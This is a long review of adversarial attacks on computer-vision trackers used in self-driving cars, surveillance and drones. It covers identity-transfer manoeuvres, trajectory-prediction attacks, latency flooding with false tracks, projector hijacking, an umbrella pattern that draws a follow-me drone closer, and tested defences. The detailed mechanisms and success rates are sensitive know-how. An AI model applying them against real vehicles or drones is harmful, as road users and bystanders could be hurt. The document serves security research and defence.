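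Wang and colleagues tested both manoeuvres in front of real cameras, one on a roof above a terrace and one on the bonnet of a Toyota Prius in an empty car park. The target walked at about 1.1 metres a second, and the attacker couldn't see the tracker's output. YOLOv5 supplied the bounding boxes, and all six trackers processed the recordings afterwards. They also filmed two SUVs 15 times. The table gives the average success rates for pedestrians over the surveillance, crossing and parallel scenes, with the rate for ordinary crossing paths in brackets.

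| Tracker | Similar clothes | Different clothes | Two SUVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 33% (13%) | 32% (12%) | 33% |
| ByteTrack | 33% (13%) | 28% (10%) | 27% |
| OC-SORT | 34% (7%) | 34% (8%) | 67% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 40% (15%) | 25% (9%) | 40% |
| BoT-SORT | 21% (6%) | 8% (1%) | 27% |
| StrongSORT | 5% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% |

The highest success rate with pedestrians was 45%, against Deep OC-SORT in two of the three scenes with similar clothes. The 67% against OC-SORT with cars is higher, but it comes from only ten successes in 15 attempts and was not compared with ordinary driving. The definition of success was also looser than in the pedestrian simulations. It was enough for either person's number to pass to the other, because the tracker can lose a person who is hidden for a while.

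SORT and ByteTrack transferred identity numbers in about one in eight ordinary encounters between people in similar clothes, so the manoeuvres multiplied the rate by about two and a half. An attacker with one chance to evade a camera would still fail more often than not.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality to human imprecision and to inaccurate bounding boxes when one person covers the other. The frame rate probably also contributed. The real cameras recorded 30 frames a second instead of 10, so a sudden stop produced a much smaller discrepancy in any one frame.

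StrongSORT looks almost immune to identity transfer in these tests. In the surveillance recordings, it never transferred a number, but it gave the attacker a new one in 60% of attempts. BoT-SORT transferred a number in 5% of attempts and gave the attacker a new one in 80%. Someone who only wants the system to lose them would therefore often succeed against both trackers, without anybody else inheriting their number.

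To test the effect on a car, Wang and colleagues connected CARLA to Apollo and had two pedestrians walk along a pavement at 1 metre a second. Without an attack, the car drove past. When the attacker performed Go-and-Stop, Apollo gave the target the attacker's number and past path. Its record then appeared to show one person turning towards the road, and the car braked hard although it was not going to hit anyone.

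A small sideways offset can produce such a turn. If the target walks half a metre closer to the road than the attacker, the combined record jumps half a metre towards the road in one frame. At 10 frames a second, that corresponds to a speed of 5 metres a second until the filter smooths it out. The test was a single case study, so it shows that an unnecessary emergency stop can happen but not how often.

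### Possible countermeasures

Wang and colleagues proposed several countermeasures but tested none of them as a defence. The most promising is measuring depth with LiDAR or several cameras. Two people who overlap almost completely in an image must be at different distances from the camera, so a tracker that compares positions in three dimensions should be much harder to confuse.

They also suggest replacing the standard Kalman filter with one that can handle non-linear movement, such as an extended Kalman filter or a particle filter. This seems less convincing. Cao and colleagues point out that extended filters still need an assumption about how objects move, and that particle filters require so much computation that visual trackers rarely use them. No motion model can predict when somebody will deliberately stop, but a filter that adjusts faster afterwards may help. Wang and colleagues credit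 StrongSORT's resistance partly to its filter, which gives confident boxes more weight and so catches up with a change of speed sooner. Attacks on StrongSORT still succeeded 77–85% of the time in the pedestrian simulations.

Developers could also tune a tracker to expect abrupt movements. Wang and colleagues warn that this would make it less accurate for the great majority of people, who walk normally, and might cause more identity switches when there is no attack.

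Appearance features helped in the real tests when the two people wore different clothes, but how a tracker uses them also matters. DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, transferred identities in 22.5–30% of ordinary encounters between people in different clothes and in 35–40% between people in similar clothes. Under attack, the rate rose to 50–75%, the highest of the seven trackers tested with pedestrians. When two people overlap, each one's box contains part of the other, so the stored features can become mixed.

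### When the track is correct but the forecast is wrong

A driver can also mislead a self-driving car by steering along a slightly unusual path, even if the car tracks every position correctly. The error then occurs in the next stage, the network that forecasts where each vehicle will go. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) described what they believe to be the first attack of this kind in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They shifted each recorded position of a vehicle by at most one metre, kept its speed and acceleration within normal limits, and searched for the shifts that caused the largest forecasting error.

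The average forecasting error rose by 167%. In 62% of cases, the forecast was off by an average of more than half a lane in the intended direction. In one example, shifts of up to half a metre made a car driving straight look as if it were changing lanes. Apollo's planning rules would then have required the self-driving car to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is more than most road cars can manage. On one of the datasets, the share of large deviations fell from 54% to 22% when the attacker tried to mislead every forecast over three seconds.

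*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) needs less information about the forecasting network. It starts from a path that already produces the wrong forecast and moves it step by step towards the original path, checking each time only whether the forecast is still wrong. The attack made the network misread a vehicle's intention in 41–81% of cases, with deviations of less than 0.45 metres.

The method sets no explicit limits on speed or acceleration. Li and colleagues rely on the small deviations to keep the path realistic, but these don't guarantee it. If positions are half a second apart, moving one of them by 0.45 metres changes the implied acceleration by up to 3.6 metres per second squared, which is close to hard braking. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) raises a different objection, that earlier attacks adjust a vehicle's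 past path but ignore whether its later movement is consistent with it.

Other researchers search for dangerous driving manoeuvres without targeting the forecasting stage in particular. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) reports 219 such attacks against the driver-assistance system openpilot and 122 against Autoware. In 73.3% of them, the victim's car hit another vehicle, a pedestrian or a stationary object.

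The two attacks need different defences. To counter misleading driving, Zhang and colleagues smoothed the recorded paths and trained the network on randomly disturbed ones, which together reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised it by 11% in normal traffic. They also found that networks which use a map are harder to mislead. After an identity transfer, even a better forecasting network would receive a history that combines two people's movements, so either the tracker has to prevent the exchange or another component has to check the tracks before the forecast.

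## Slowing the tracker down with false tracks

A tracker can also fail by reporting the right objects too late. In a latency attack, the attacker gives a system so much extra work that its output arrives after the car needed it. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the output may not change, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack. A delay may also have little effect on tracking scores. On the KITTI driving videos, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that delaying the camera and the LiDAR by the same five frames (half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres) lowered MOTA by only 1.4%.

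### Why flooding the detector has a ceiling

Older latency attacks on cameras target non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes. This step compares boxes in pairs, so doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work. Two of these attacks, Phantom Sponges and Overload, therefore fill the image with false boxes.

The slowdown is limited because detectors usually cap the number of boxes they pass to the tracker. Suppose the cap is 100 and the attacker fills it with the same false boxes in every frame. The tracker then holds 100 tracks and compares each with 100 new boxes, making 10,000 comparisons a frame, while a scene with 20 tracks and 20 boxes needs 400.

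Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, found a way around the cap, which limits the boxes in a single frame but not the tracks that build up over many frames. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for $R$ frames, so false boxes from all those frames can leave tracks behind. If $D$ is the cap, the worst case is

$$m = R\,D \text{ tracks} \quad\text{and}\quad m\,D = R\,D^2 \text{ comparisons per frame}.$$

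With a cap of 100 and $R = 30$, the tracker stores 3,000 tracks and makes 300,000 comparisons a frame, 750 times as many as in the ordinary scene. The worst-case running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows even faster than the number of comparisons.

### Creating false tracks and keeping them alive

To get near the worst case, the attacker has to stop new false boxes from matching existing false tracks. SlowTrack divides the image into regions and makes false boxes appear in one region at a time.

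Suppose an attacker uses 30 regions of the image against a tracker that starts a track at the first detection. In frame 1, the attacker makes 100 false boxes appear in the first region, and they start 100 tracks. In frame 2, the boxes appear in the second region, too far away to match those tracks, so they start 100 more. After 30 frames, or one second of video, the tracker holds 3,000 tracks. The second stage begins in frame 31, when the attacker makes boxes reappear in the first region just before the tracker would delete the tracks there. This renews those tracks, and the attacker then does the same in the other regions in turn.

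A higher hit count $H$ does little to prevent this. The attacker has to show each region for $H$ consecutive frames at the start, but needs only one frame to renew it. The attacker can maintain at most $R - H + 1$ regions, so $H = 3$ still allows 28 regions and 2,800 tracks.

SlowTrack uses three losses to compute the changes to the image. The score loss raises the confidence of the chosen boxes above the detector's threshold. The area loss shrinks the boxes so that more of them survive non-maximum suppression. The matching loss makes the returning boxes resemble the tracks they are meant to renew. In a test with SORT on the MOT17 videos, the full attack added 50.9 times the normal processing time. It added 38.3 times without the matching loss, 34.0 times without the area loss, and no extra time without the score loss.

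### Delays and simulated crashes

Ma and colleagues tested SlowTrack on SORT, FairMOT, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT, using MOT17, ten BDD100K driving videos and three graphics cards. The attacker can change every pixel slightly and knows the detector completely, but doesn't need the tracker's exact settings. On average, the attack added 28.4 times the normal processing time, compared with 17.4 times for Overload and 8.6 times for Phantom Sponges, two older attacks. The paper claims a 2.9-fold advantage over the two older attacks together, but the advantage over Overload alone is about 1.6-fold.

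The next table shows the processing time per frame on MOT17 with one of the graphics cards, followed by the share of simulated drives that ended in a crash.

| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 199 ms, 15% | 411 ms, 35% | 1,082 ms, 95% |
| FairMOT | 359 ms, 20% | 914 ms, 40% | 1,731 ms, 100% |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms, 0% | 427 ms, 40% | 621 ms, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms, 45% | 3,195 ms, 50% | 4,101 ms, 100% |

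Ma and colleagues simulated the drives in LGSVL, adding a modelled delay to Apollo's perception. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the victim car approached a junction with a stop sign. Each percentage in the table combines ten runs of each scenario. No crashes occurred without an attack.

The SlowTrack paper gives a crash rate of about 95% in its abstract and results but 70% in its introduction. The higher figure matches the detailed results of 76 crashes in 80 runs.

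The crash rates don't fit the delays. ByteTrack crashed in 85% of runs under SlowTrack with a delay of about 0.6 seconds, while BoT-SORT crashed in only 50% under Overload with a delay of over three seconds. If the delay were the only thing the simulation added, the longer one should have caused more crashes. According to the paper, the modelled delays also came from measurements of SORT, so it is unclear how the other three trackers got their own crash rates. The simulation makes it plausible that a one-second delay causes collisions, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

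### Projecting false objects in a car park

SlowTrack needs access to the camera feed to alter its pixels. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a projector to play a looping video of patterns onto surfaces in the scene. The projector covers only part of the camera's view, so dividing that part into regions would leave room for few false boxes in each.

The patterns therefore all use the whole projected area but produce boxes of different shapes. One makes the detector report many small, wide objects, and another many small, tall ones. A wide box of 20 by 5 pixels and a tall one of 5 by 20 with the same centre share 25 of the 175 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.14. A tracker that requires an IoU of 0.3 to match boxes would therefore start a new track for the second one. Repeating the patterns renews the tracks before they expire.

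Ma and colleagues filmed the projections in two car-park scenes, a U-turn and a left turn, while the camera moved as it would on a car. They ran the recordings through YOLOv5 with SORT, OC-SORT and the newer tracker BoostTrack+ on three computers. Processing a frame took 2.5 seconds on average, with 1,918 stored tracks. The delay ranged from 0.8 seconds with OC-SORT to 5.7 seconds with BoostTrack+, which also computes appearance features for every box. Tracking accounted for about 99% of the delay. When they adapted SlowTrack for the projector, it produced 935 tracks but a delay of only 0.28 seconds, presumably because its regions hold fewer boxes, which means fewer comparisons per frame.

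The attack also hides most of its false tracks from the planner, which might otherwise stop the car before a crash. In a digital test with SORT, the tracker stored about 2,400 tracks but passed only four to the rest of the system. The tracker passed on 13 with SlowTrack's strategy of separate regions.

In simulation, Ma and colleagues added the average delay they had measured with OC-SORT, slightly under a second. The car hit a vehicle changing lanes or ran a stop sign in 97% of runs at 25 to 35 miles an hour. The paper's text reports a rate of 0% for the two older attacks, although its table shows that SlowTrack succeeded in 20% of stop-sign runs at the highest speed.

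The researchers did not test a real self-driving car, and a live system might respond differently from one processing a recording. If a tracker took 2.5 seconds to process each frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second, it would have to skip about 74 of every 75 frames and would miss most of the projected patterns. False tracks would then build up more slowly. But they would also last longer, because $R$ usually counts processed frames, and 30 of those would take 75 seconds.

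The attacker also has to know the detector. Patterns computed for YOLOv5 alone caused almost no delay with YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, while those computed for all three caused delays of three to seven seconds in digital tests. Bright daylight and a lack of suitable surfaces also limit the projector.

### How later tests compare

An independent rerun of SlowTrack produced a smaller slowdown than the original study. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. On one MOT17 video, the attack raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. The whole system took about 4.5 times as long as normal, compared with 10 to 12 times for ByteTrack on MOT17 in the original study. The slowest 1% of frames took at least about 191 milliseconds.

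With a cap of 500 boxes and $R = 30$, the theoretical worst case was 15,000 tracks, and the attack reached about a ninth of that. Gu and colleagues used only the part of the released code that raises confidence, without the area and matching losses, but they put no limit on how much it could alter the image. They repeated the test on six other MOT17 videos. The attack failed on one, where the number of tracks rose only from 41.5 to 50.2.

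Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression, the step that older attacks targeted. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed that false boxes from these detectors still slow the tracker. They prepared a fixed pattern for each of three such detectors and added it to KITTI driving videos. When the pattern changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, the total time with ByteTrack rose by 9–47% and no frame missed a 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, the time with the detector YOLOv10 was 6.9 times as long for ByteTrack and 13.5 times as long for OC-SORT. ByteTrack missed the deadline in 62% of frames, and OC-SORT missed it in all of them.

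These results suggest that delays of several seconds require a strong disturbance, a slow tracker or both. Gu and colleagues also cite EVADE, a 2025 evaluation framework, which found that several published attacks on non-maximum suppression lost most of their effect on other hardware or in other model formats.

### Filters, caps and time budgets

Stricter thresholds are the easiest remedy, but they help little. When Ma and colleagues raised SORT's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 in the SlowTrack tests, the attack still produced 68 times the normal number of tracks, down from 92 times. In the SlowPerception tests, they also tried filtering the image before detection. Blurring it or passing it through a denoising network reduced the false tracks to around 500, but the number returned almost to its previous level once the attacker took the filter into account. Filters strong enough to withstand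 this also made the detector miss real objects.

Driving systems often discard irrelevant classes before tracking. This would remove many of TrackFlood's false boxes, which included chairs, umbrellas and a dining table, but it protects less against SlowPerception, which lets the attacker choose the class of the false boxes.

Shortening the reserved age $R$ lowers the worst case in direct proportion. With a cap of 100 boxes, reducing $R$ from 30 to 5 cuts the maximum number of false tracks from 3,000 to 500, but the tracker also drops hidden cars sooner.

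A cap on stored tracks addresses the build-up itself. The SlowPerception paper suggests one but doesn't test it. TrackShield, the defence that Gu and colleagues built, limits how many tracks and boxes enter each round of matching. If the number of tracks or unmatched boxes looks abnormal, it also limits new tracks and deletes young or poorly matched ones. In the main timing test, these limits allowed at most 564 comparisons a frame. The results for that video are as follows, with accuracy measured in a separate run:

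| Condition | Stored tracks | Tracking time | Real boxes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 32% |
| No attack, TrackShield | 20.5 | 4.4 ms | 33% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 68% |
| Attack, TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 99.8% |

TrackShield restores the tracker's speed with little downside in normal operation, but under attack the tracker loses almost everyone in the scene. The defence limits the number of boxes by keeping those with the highest confidence scores, and the attack gives the false boxes high scores. During a sustained alarm, it also deletes every new track, real or false. When Gu and colleagues relaxed the deletion rule, the tracker still missed over 95% of the real boxes. They argue that timely but poor output at least lets a monitoring or fallback system react. This is reasonable, but it means the car needs such a system.

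The time a cap saves also depends on where it is applied. With a version of BoT-SORT that uses appearance features, TrackShield reduced the tracking time under attack from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds a frame. Nearly all the remaining time went into computing features for false boxes before the cap took effect. In the TrackFlood study, Gu and colleagues avoided this computation by placing a cap between the detector and the tracker. With the detector RT-DETR, a limit of ten boxes almost eliminated the slowdown but kept only 42% of the boxes it detected in unaltered video. A cap low enough to stop a mild attack can therefore discard real objects even without an attack.

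None of these studies tested a strict time budget, which would stop the matching once a frame had taken too long. TrackShield counts tracks and boxes instead of measuring time, because a time limit needs adjusting for each device and can trigger when the processor overheats or other programs compete for it. With a time budget, designers must also decide what the tracker should report when time runs out. It could let the existing tracks coast, but then it would not pick up a pedestrian who had just stepped into the road. The car could brake whenever tracking runs late, which would prevent many of the simulated collisions but would let an attacker stop the car at will.

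## Single-object trackers and the drones that use them

A drone that films a cyclist only has to follow the person its user selected, so it can use a single-object tracker, which needs neither a detector nor an association step. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) points out that the hijacking method of Jia and colleagues doesn't work against many such trackers, because it exploits a velocity estimate that they don't have. But a tracker that relies on one stored picture and searches only part of the image has other weaknesses.

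### Matching a stored picture

Most published attacks on single-object trackers target Siamese trackers, which process two images with the same neural network. One is the template, a small crop of the target from the first frame. The other is the search region, a larger crop of the new frame around where the tracker last found the target. In SiamRPN++, a widely studied example, the template is resized to 127 by 127 pixels and the search region to 255 by 255.

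The network converts both crops into grids of features. The tracker then slides the template's features across those of the search region and calculates how well they match at each position. This gives a response map, a 25-by-25 grid that scores how likely each cell is to contain the target. For every cell, the network also estimates the position and size of a box around the target. The tracker reports the box with the highest score and places the next search region around it.

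Most trackers adjust the scores before choosing a box, because a real target seldom jumps or changes size abruptly. One adjustment is a bell-shaped window that favours boxes near the centre of the search region. Suppose the final score is 60% response and 40% window, and the window's value is 1 at the centre, 0.75 four cells away and 0.07 ten cells away. A real target at the centre with a response of 0.5 scores 0.70. A false peak with a response of 0.9 beats it from four cells away (0.84) but not from ten (0.57).

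Moving the predicted box in several small steps works better than moving it in one large jump. Neighbouring cells in SiamRPN++ are 8 pixels apart, so a false peak four cells from the centre moves the box by 32 pixels. If the attacker repeats this in every frame and the target stays still, the search region is centred 160 pixels from the target after five frames. A target 64 pixels wide is completely outside that region, so the tracker can't find it even if the attack stops.

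This makes errors last longer than in MOT, where the detector scans the whole image in every frame and a lost car gets a new track after $H$ detections. A single-object tracker that has drifted keeps following whatever most resembles its template, unless it can search more widely or the user reselects the target.

The template is another weak point because most Siamese trackers never update it, so a flaw in the first frame affects every later comparison. *One Shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking With Dual Attention* (Chen, 2020) showed that slightly changing the target's pixels in only the first frame could make Siamese trackers fail in later ones.

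### One perturbation for a whole video

The damage an altered template does depends on how the attacker computes the change. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) reports that Chen's method solves an optimisation problem over the full video, which is too slow for a live attack. The cooling-shrinking attack generates the change in 3 milliseconds but does much less harm. In the paper's tests on OTB100, a set of 100 videos, it lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ only from 91% to 80.9%. Precision here is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box is within 20 pixels of the true centre.

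When the cooling-shrinking attack also altered every search region, precision fell to 48.4%. This required a new computation for each frame, which took 4.7 seconds in total for an average video. Nakka and Salzmann wanted a similar effect from a single computation. They trained a network that takes the template as input and produces one perturbation in 8 milliseconds. The attacker adds this perturbation to the search region in every frame and leaves the template unchanged.

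The training aims to lower the response to the real target and shrink its box, and also to create a strong false peak a few cells away. With colour values changed by at most 8 of 255 levels, precision fell to 18.3%, compared with 54.0% when the training did not include the false peak. Planting a false peak thus did much more damage than weakening the real one, just as a false box does more lasting damage than a missing one in MOT. The attack worked best with the false peak four to eight cells from the centre. At ten cells, precision was 28.7%, which Nakka and Salzmann attribute to the window.

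The VOT2018 benchmark restarts the tracker on the real target after every failure, so the number of restarts reflects the attack's damage. The attack raised SiamRPN++'s restarts from 69 to 1,524 in about 21,000 frames, or one every 14 frames. The benchmark's main score, which combines accuracy with the number of failures, fell from 0.340 to 0.017. On UAV123, a set of videos filmed from drones, a stronger perturbation of 16 levels lowered precision from 81.3% to 13.9%.

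Some trackers for long videos guard against drift by enlarging the search region to 850 by 850 pixels when their confidence drops below 0.8, so that they can find the target again. An attack that only weakens the real target triggers this search, but a false peak with a confidence above 0.8 doesn't. On long videos, the attack lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.18.

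The attacker can also steer the tracker by preparing perturbations for 12 directions and choosing the best one in each frame. This steering is fairly crude. When Nakka and Salzmann tried to move the tracker's box diagonally at a constant speed, it stayed within 20 pixels of the planned path in 53.7% of frames on OTB100.

The attack had mixed results against trackers other than the one it was designed for. It lowered precision from 84.0% to 20.6% for SiamMask and from 85.5% to 28.1% for a version of SiamRPN++ with a smaller network. But it lowered the precision of SiamFC, an older tracker with a different structure, only from 76.2% to 74.7%.

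### A false target that works in any video

This method still needs a new perturbation for each video. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the Siamese tracker SiamFC++ that is prepared entirely in advance. The attack adds a faint universal pattern to the template and a small translucent patch to each search region, where the attacker wants the tracker to go. The patch serves as a false target, and the attacker steers the tracker by moving it.

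The patch normally lies beside the real target and leaves the target's pixels unchanged, so the tracker would still respond strongly to the target. Li and colleagues therefore trained the template pattern together with the patch. The altered template matches the real target less well and the patch better.

They measured how much the predicted box overlapped the real target and how much it overlapped a false target that moved alongside. An average overlap of 1 would mean perfect tracking.

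| Videos | Real target, no attack | Real target, under attack | False target, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB2015 | 0.642 | 0.063 | 0.759 |
| GOT-10k (validation set) | 0.760 | 0.153 | 0.840 |
| LaSOT | 0.525 | 0.069 | 0.691 |

The tracker overlapped the false target more closely than it did the real one in unaltered video. On the 2016, 2018 and 2019 editions of the VOT benchmark, the main score fell from 0.460, 0.426 and 0.243 to 0.010 or less. The false path was an easy one, though, because it kept the edges of the two boxes two pixels apart, so the patch never had to lead the tracker away from the target's surroundings.

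Li and colleagues say the template pattern is necessary, but on GOT-10k an opaque patch with an unaltered template still reached an overlap of 0.78 with the false target, compared with 0.84 for the full method. The main benefit of altering the template seems to be that the patch can be less conspicuous.

Both methods add their patterns to the crops that the tracker has already cut out and resized, so they require more than access to the camera feed. An attacker who can edit only the full camera image would have to predict where the tracker will crop next and at what scale. Attackers also have to know the tracker's network, or hope that a pattern made for a similar one transfers. Li and colleagues report that their attack also worked against SiamRPN, SiamRPN++ and Ocean, another Siamese tracker.

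The IoU attack of 2021 does not require knowledge of the tracker's network. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a black-box method that builds its perturbation step by step from predicted IoU scores. The attacker sees only the boxes that the tracker reports. If a small change to the image lowers the box's overlap with the original one, the attacker keeps the change and tries another. These repeated trials are easy to run on a recording but much harder on a drone in flight.

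### What changes with transformers

A Siamese tracker computes the features of the template and the search region separately and compares them at the end. Transformer trackers such as MixFormer and OSTrack divide both crops into small patches and process them together. In each layer, every patch can influence every other, so the network can extract features that distinguish this particular target from its surroundings. The comparison is more thorough, but these trackers still rely on a template, a search region and a response map.

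Liang and colleagues retrained a range of older attacks against AVTrack, a transformer tracker for drones, and tested them on drone videos. These are the precision scores for two of their six benchmarks:

| Attack on AVTrack | DTB70 | UAV123 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| Random noise | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Cooling-shrinking attack | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| One universal perturbation | 48.2% | 54.3% |
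| RTAA (new optimisation in each frame) | 19.0% | 27.3% |

The cooling-shrinking attack cut AVTrack's precision on DTB70 by only about a sixth, compared with almost half for SiamRPN++ on OTB100. The videos differ, so this is only weak evidence that transformers resist the attack better. RTAA, a 2020 attack that tries to make a wrong position look correct to the tracker, still worked very well. But it slowed the combined processing from 79.5 to 4.6 frames a second, so it would struggle to keep up with a live camera. Switching to a transformer doesn't seem to protect a tracker from an attacker who has enough computing time.

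### Moving the box with a projector

Muller and colleagues extended the idea behind RTAA from digital to physical attacks with AttrackZone, which projects patterns onto surfaces in the scene to move a Siamese tracker's box off its target. They describe it as the first physical hijacking attack on these trackers. Like MOT hijacking, it can move a box into the victim's path (move-in) or out of it (move-out).

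A projector can't change the sky or a window, so the attacker must first find usable surfaces. They film the scene with their own camera from roughly the victim's viewpoint, for example from a drone, and measure it with LiDAR or a stereo camera. Software then discards measured points that are out of the projector's range or outside the victim's view, maps the rest onto the camera image, and marks the pixels around them as usable.

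The attacker then chooses where the box should go and how large it should be. For each frame, the software changes the usable pixels in small steps to increase

$$L = \big[L_c(p_c) - L_c(p_c^*)\big] + \lambda\,\big[L_r(p_r) - L_r(p_r^*)\big].$$

Here $L_c$ measures the tracker's error in separating target from background, and $L_r$ measures its error in placing the box. The labels $p_c$ and $p_r$ describe the correct result, while $p_c^*$ and $p_r^*$ describe the false one. $L$ grows as the tracker's output moves away from the correct labels and toward the false ones. Increasing $L$ therefore shifts the strongest response from the real target to the attacker's chosen location, and the next search region shifts with it.

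Some systems smooth a tracker's output with a Kalman filter, which would suppress a sudden jump. The software therefore passes each result through such a filter and discards the pattern if the overlap falls below 70%. The attacker can also split a long movement into smaller ones.

Muller and colleagues tested AttrackZone on SiamRPN and two versions of DaSiamRPN, which learns to ignore objects that resemble its target. They computed patterns for each tracker and tried them on all three.

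| Test | Size | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns added to benchmark videos | 15 videos | 95.5% |
| Patterns added to CARLA simulations | 15 scenes | 91.1% |
| Projector, patterns prepared in advance | 9 attacks per source tracker | 89% |
| Projector, patterns computed live | 5 to 11 attacks per source tracker | 80.8% |

The attacks usually took 10 to 100 frames, or 0.3 to 3 seconds. For the road tests, the researchers drove a pickup truck or a saloon car in front of the victim's vehicle, projected the patterns and ran the trackers on the victim's video. In one surveillance test, a person entered a campus building while the projector lit the wall opposite and moved the tracker's box away from the person.

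A move-out attack counted as a success when the box no longer overlapped its original area, and a move-in attack when the box reached the horizontal centre of the image. These tests therefore show that the tracker reported a false position, but no car braked or crashed as a result. Some published rates don't fit the stated numbers of trials. For example, 71.4% and 85.7% correspond to five and six successes out of seven, not nine. The real-world averages are best read as showing only that most attempts worked.

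Live attacks did worse because the laptop produced only 2.5 patterns a second instead of 30. At 30 km/h, a car travels more than three metres between patterns, and by then the surfaces in view have shifted. Preparing the patterns in advance avoids this delay but requires the attacker to know the victim's route. It also fails when something unexpected happens, such as another car passing through the scene.

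### Why the projector needs dim light

Half of the failures with prepared patterns occurred because other light, such as the tail lights of the car in front, washed out the patterns. The researchers ran their street tests at night, and they say a daytime attack would need a much more powerful projector.

An attack in daylight would need a more powerful projector. By a rough calculation, a small projector that emits 300 lumens and lights two square metres adds about 150 lux. On an overcast day, the surface may already receive 10,000 lux, so the projector brightens it by only 1.5%. In the edited benchmark videos, the patterns changed each colour value by an average of almost 6% of its full range. But on a street lit at 10 lux, the projector is by far the strongest light on the surface.

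The attack is also harder because it has to light a large area. In the successful real-world tests, the patterns covered around 62% of the victim's camera image on average, usually far more than two square metres. An open field may have no suitable surface for them.

### Whether any of this applies to cars

Ma and colleagues raised a second objection in their 2023 workshop paper on hijacking. As far as they knew, no self-driving system used a Siamese single-object tracker directly, because a car has to follow many objects at once. Apollo and Autoware use multi-object tracking (MOT).

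Muller and colleagues acknowledge that the trackers they attacked can follow only one object. They say that some closed-source systems track several objects by running a separate Siamese tracker for each, and that AttrackZone would work the same way on those, but they left testing this for future work. Even if they are right, a system that also runs a detector on every frame could detect that a car is still where its box used to be.

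The objection is convincing for cars, at least those whose software has been published. It is weaker for a security camera that follows one intruder, and it does not apply to a drone whose only task is to follow one person.

### How a shrinking box pulls a drone closer

Police use drones that follow a person automatically, and hobbyists use them to film themselves. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) cites these uses and a stalking case, so the "attacker" may be somebody defending themselves. Making such a drone lose its target helps only briefly, because the operator can select the person again. A drone that comes within reach can be caught with a net or knocked down, which may reveal who was flying it.

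Most of these drones judge distance from the size of the tracked box. A simple camera model gives

$$d = \frac{f\,s}{p},$$

where $d$ is the distance, $s$ the real size of the object, $p$ its size in pixels and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. The drone doesn't know $s$. It remembers the size of the box when tracking began and flies forwards or backwards to keep it constant. If the box shrinks, the drone behaves as if the person had moved away and flies closer.

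Xie and colleagues shrink the tracker's bounding box with a pattern printed on an umbrella. The person being tracked opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, covering at least their upper body. The pattern makes the tracker mistake a small part of the umbrella for the whole person. An umbrella is large, fairly flat and easy to carry, and unlike a projector it works in daylight.

Suppose the drone starts 12 metres from a person who is 1.7 metres tall, and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The person's bounding box is 142 pixels high. The person raises an umbrella one metre across, and the tracker locks onto a part of it that is 40 centimetres high. The new box is 33 pixels high, so the drone advances until the box is 142 pixels high again, and stops 2.8 metres away.

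The drone would come within half a metre only if the tracker locked onto a part of the umbrella just 7 centimetres across. From 12 metres away, such a part covers about 6 pixels, too few to show much of a pattern. The attack therefore has to work in stages, with the tracker switching to smaller and smaller parts of the umbrella as the drone approaches and its camera captures more detail.

The researchers call this progressive distance-pulling. They simulate how the umbrella looks from a series of decreasing distances and optimise one pattern for all of them. At each simulated distance $d_t$, the box must cover at most a fraction

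$$r_t = \frac{d_{t+1}}{\lambda\,d_0}$$

of the umbrella's width for the drone to reach the next distance. Here $d_0$ is the starting distance and $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, or 0.59 in the example. The optimisation also raises the tracker's confidence, because a drone may ignore uncertain results, and it includes small random changes in angle and colour. The finished pattern looks like a cascade of similar shapes, whereas a pattern optimised without this method resembles a standing person.

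### From video to drones in the air

Xie and colleagues first tested the patterns on video of four people in several outdoor places. They counted a frame as a success if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. They averaged the results over a range of size and confidence limits. For comparison, they also tried a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella.

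| Pattern | MixFormer (transformer) | Three versions of SiamRPN, average |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the person | 46.3% | 32.5% |
| Optimised without distance-pulling stages | 42.0% | 31.1% |
| Optimised with distance-pulling stages | 78.7% | 45.2% |

The transformer tracker was the easiest to fool, despite its more thorough comparison of the two crops. Without the stages, the optimised pattern did slightly worse than the photograph. The optimised pattern was more useful when neither the person nor the place had appeared in training. In those tests, the staged pattern scored 34.0% over all four trackers and the photographs scored 12.6%.

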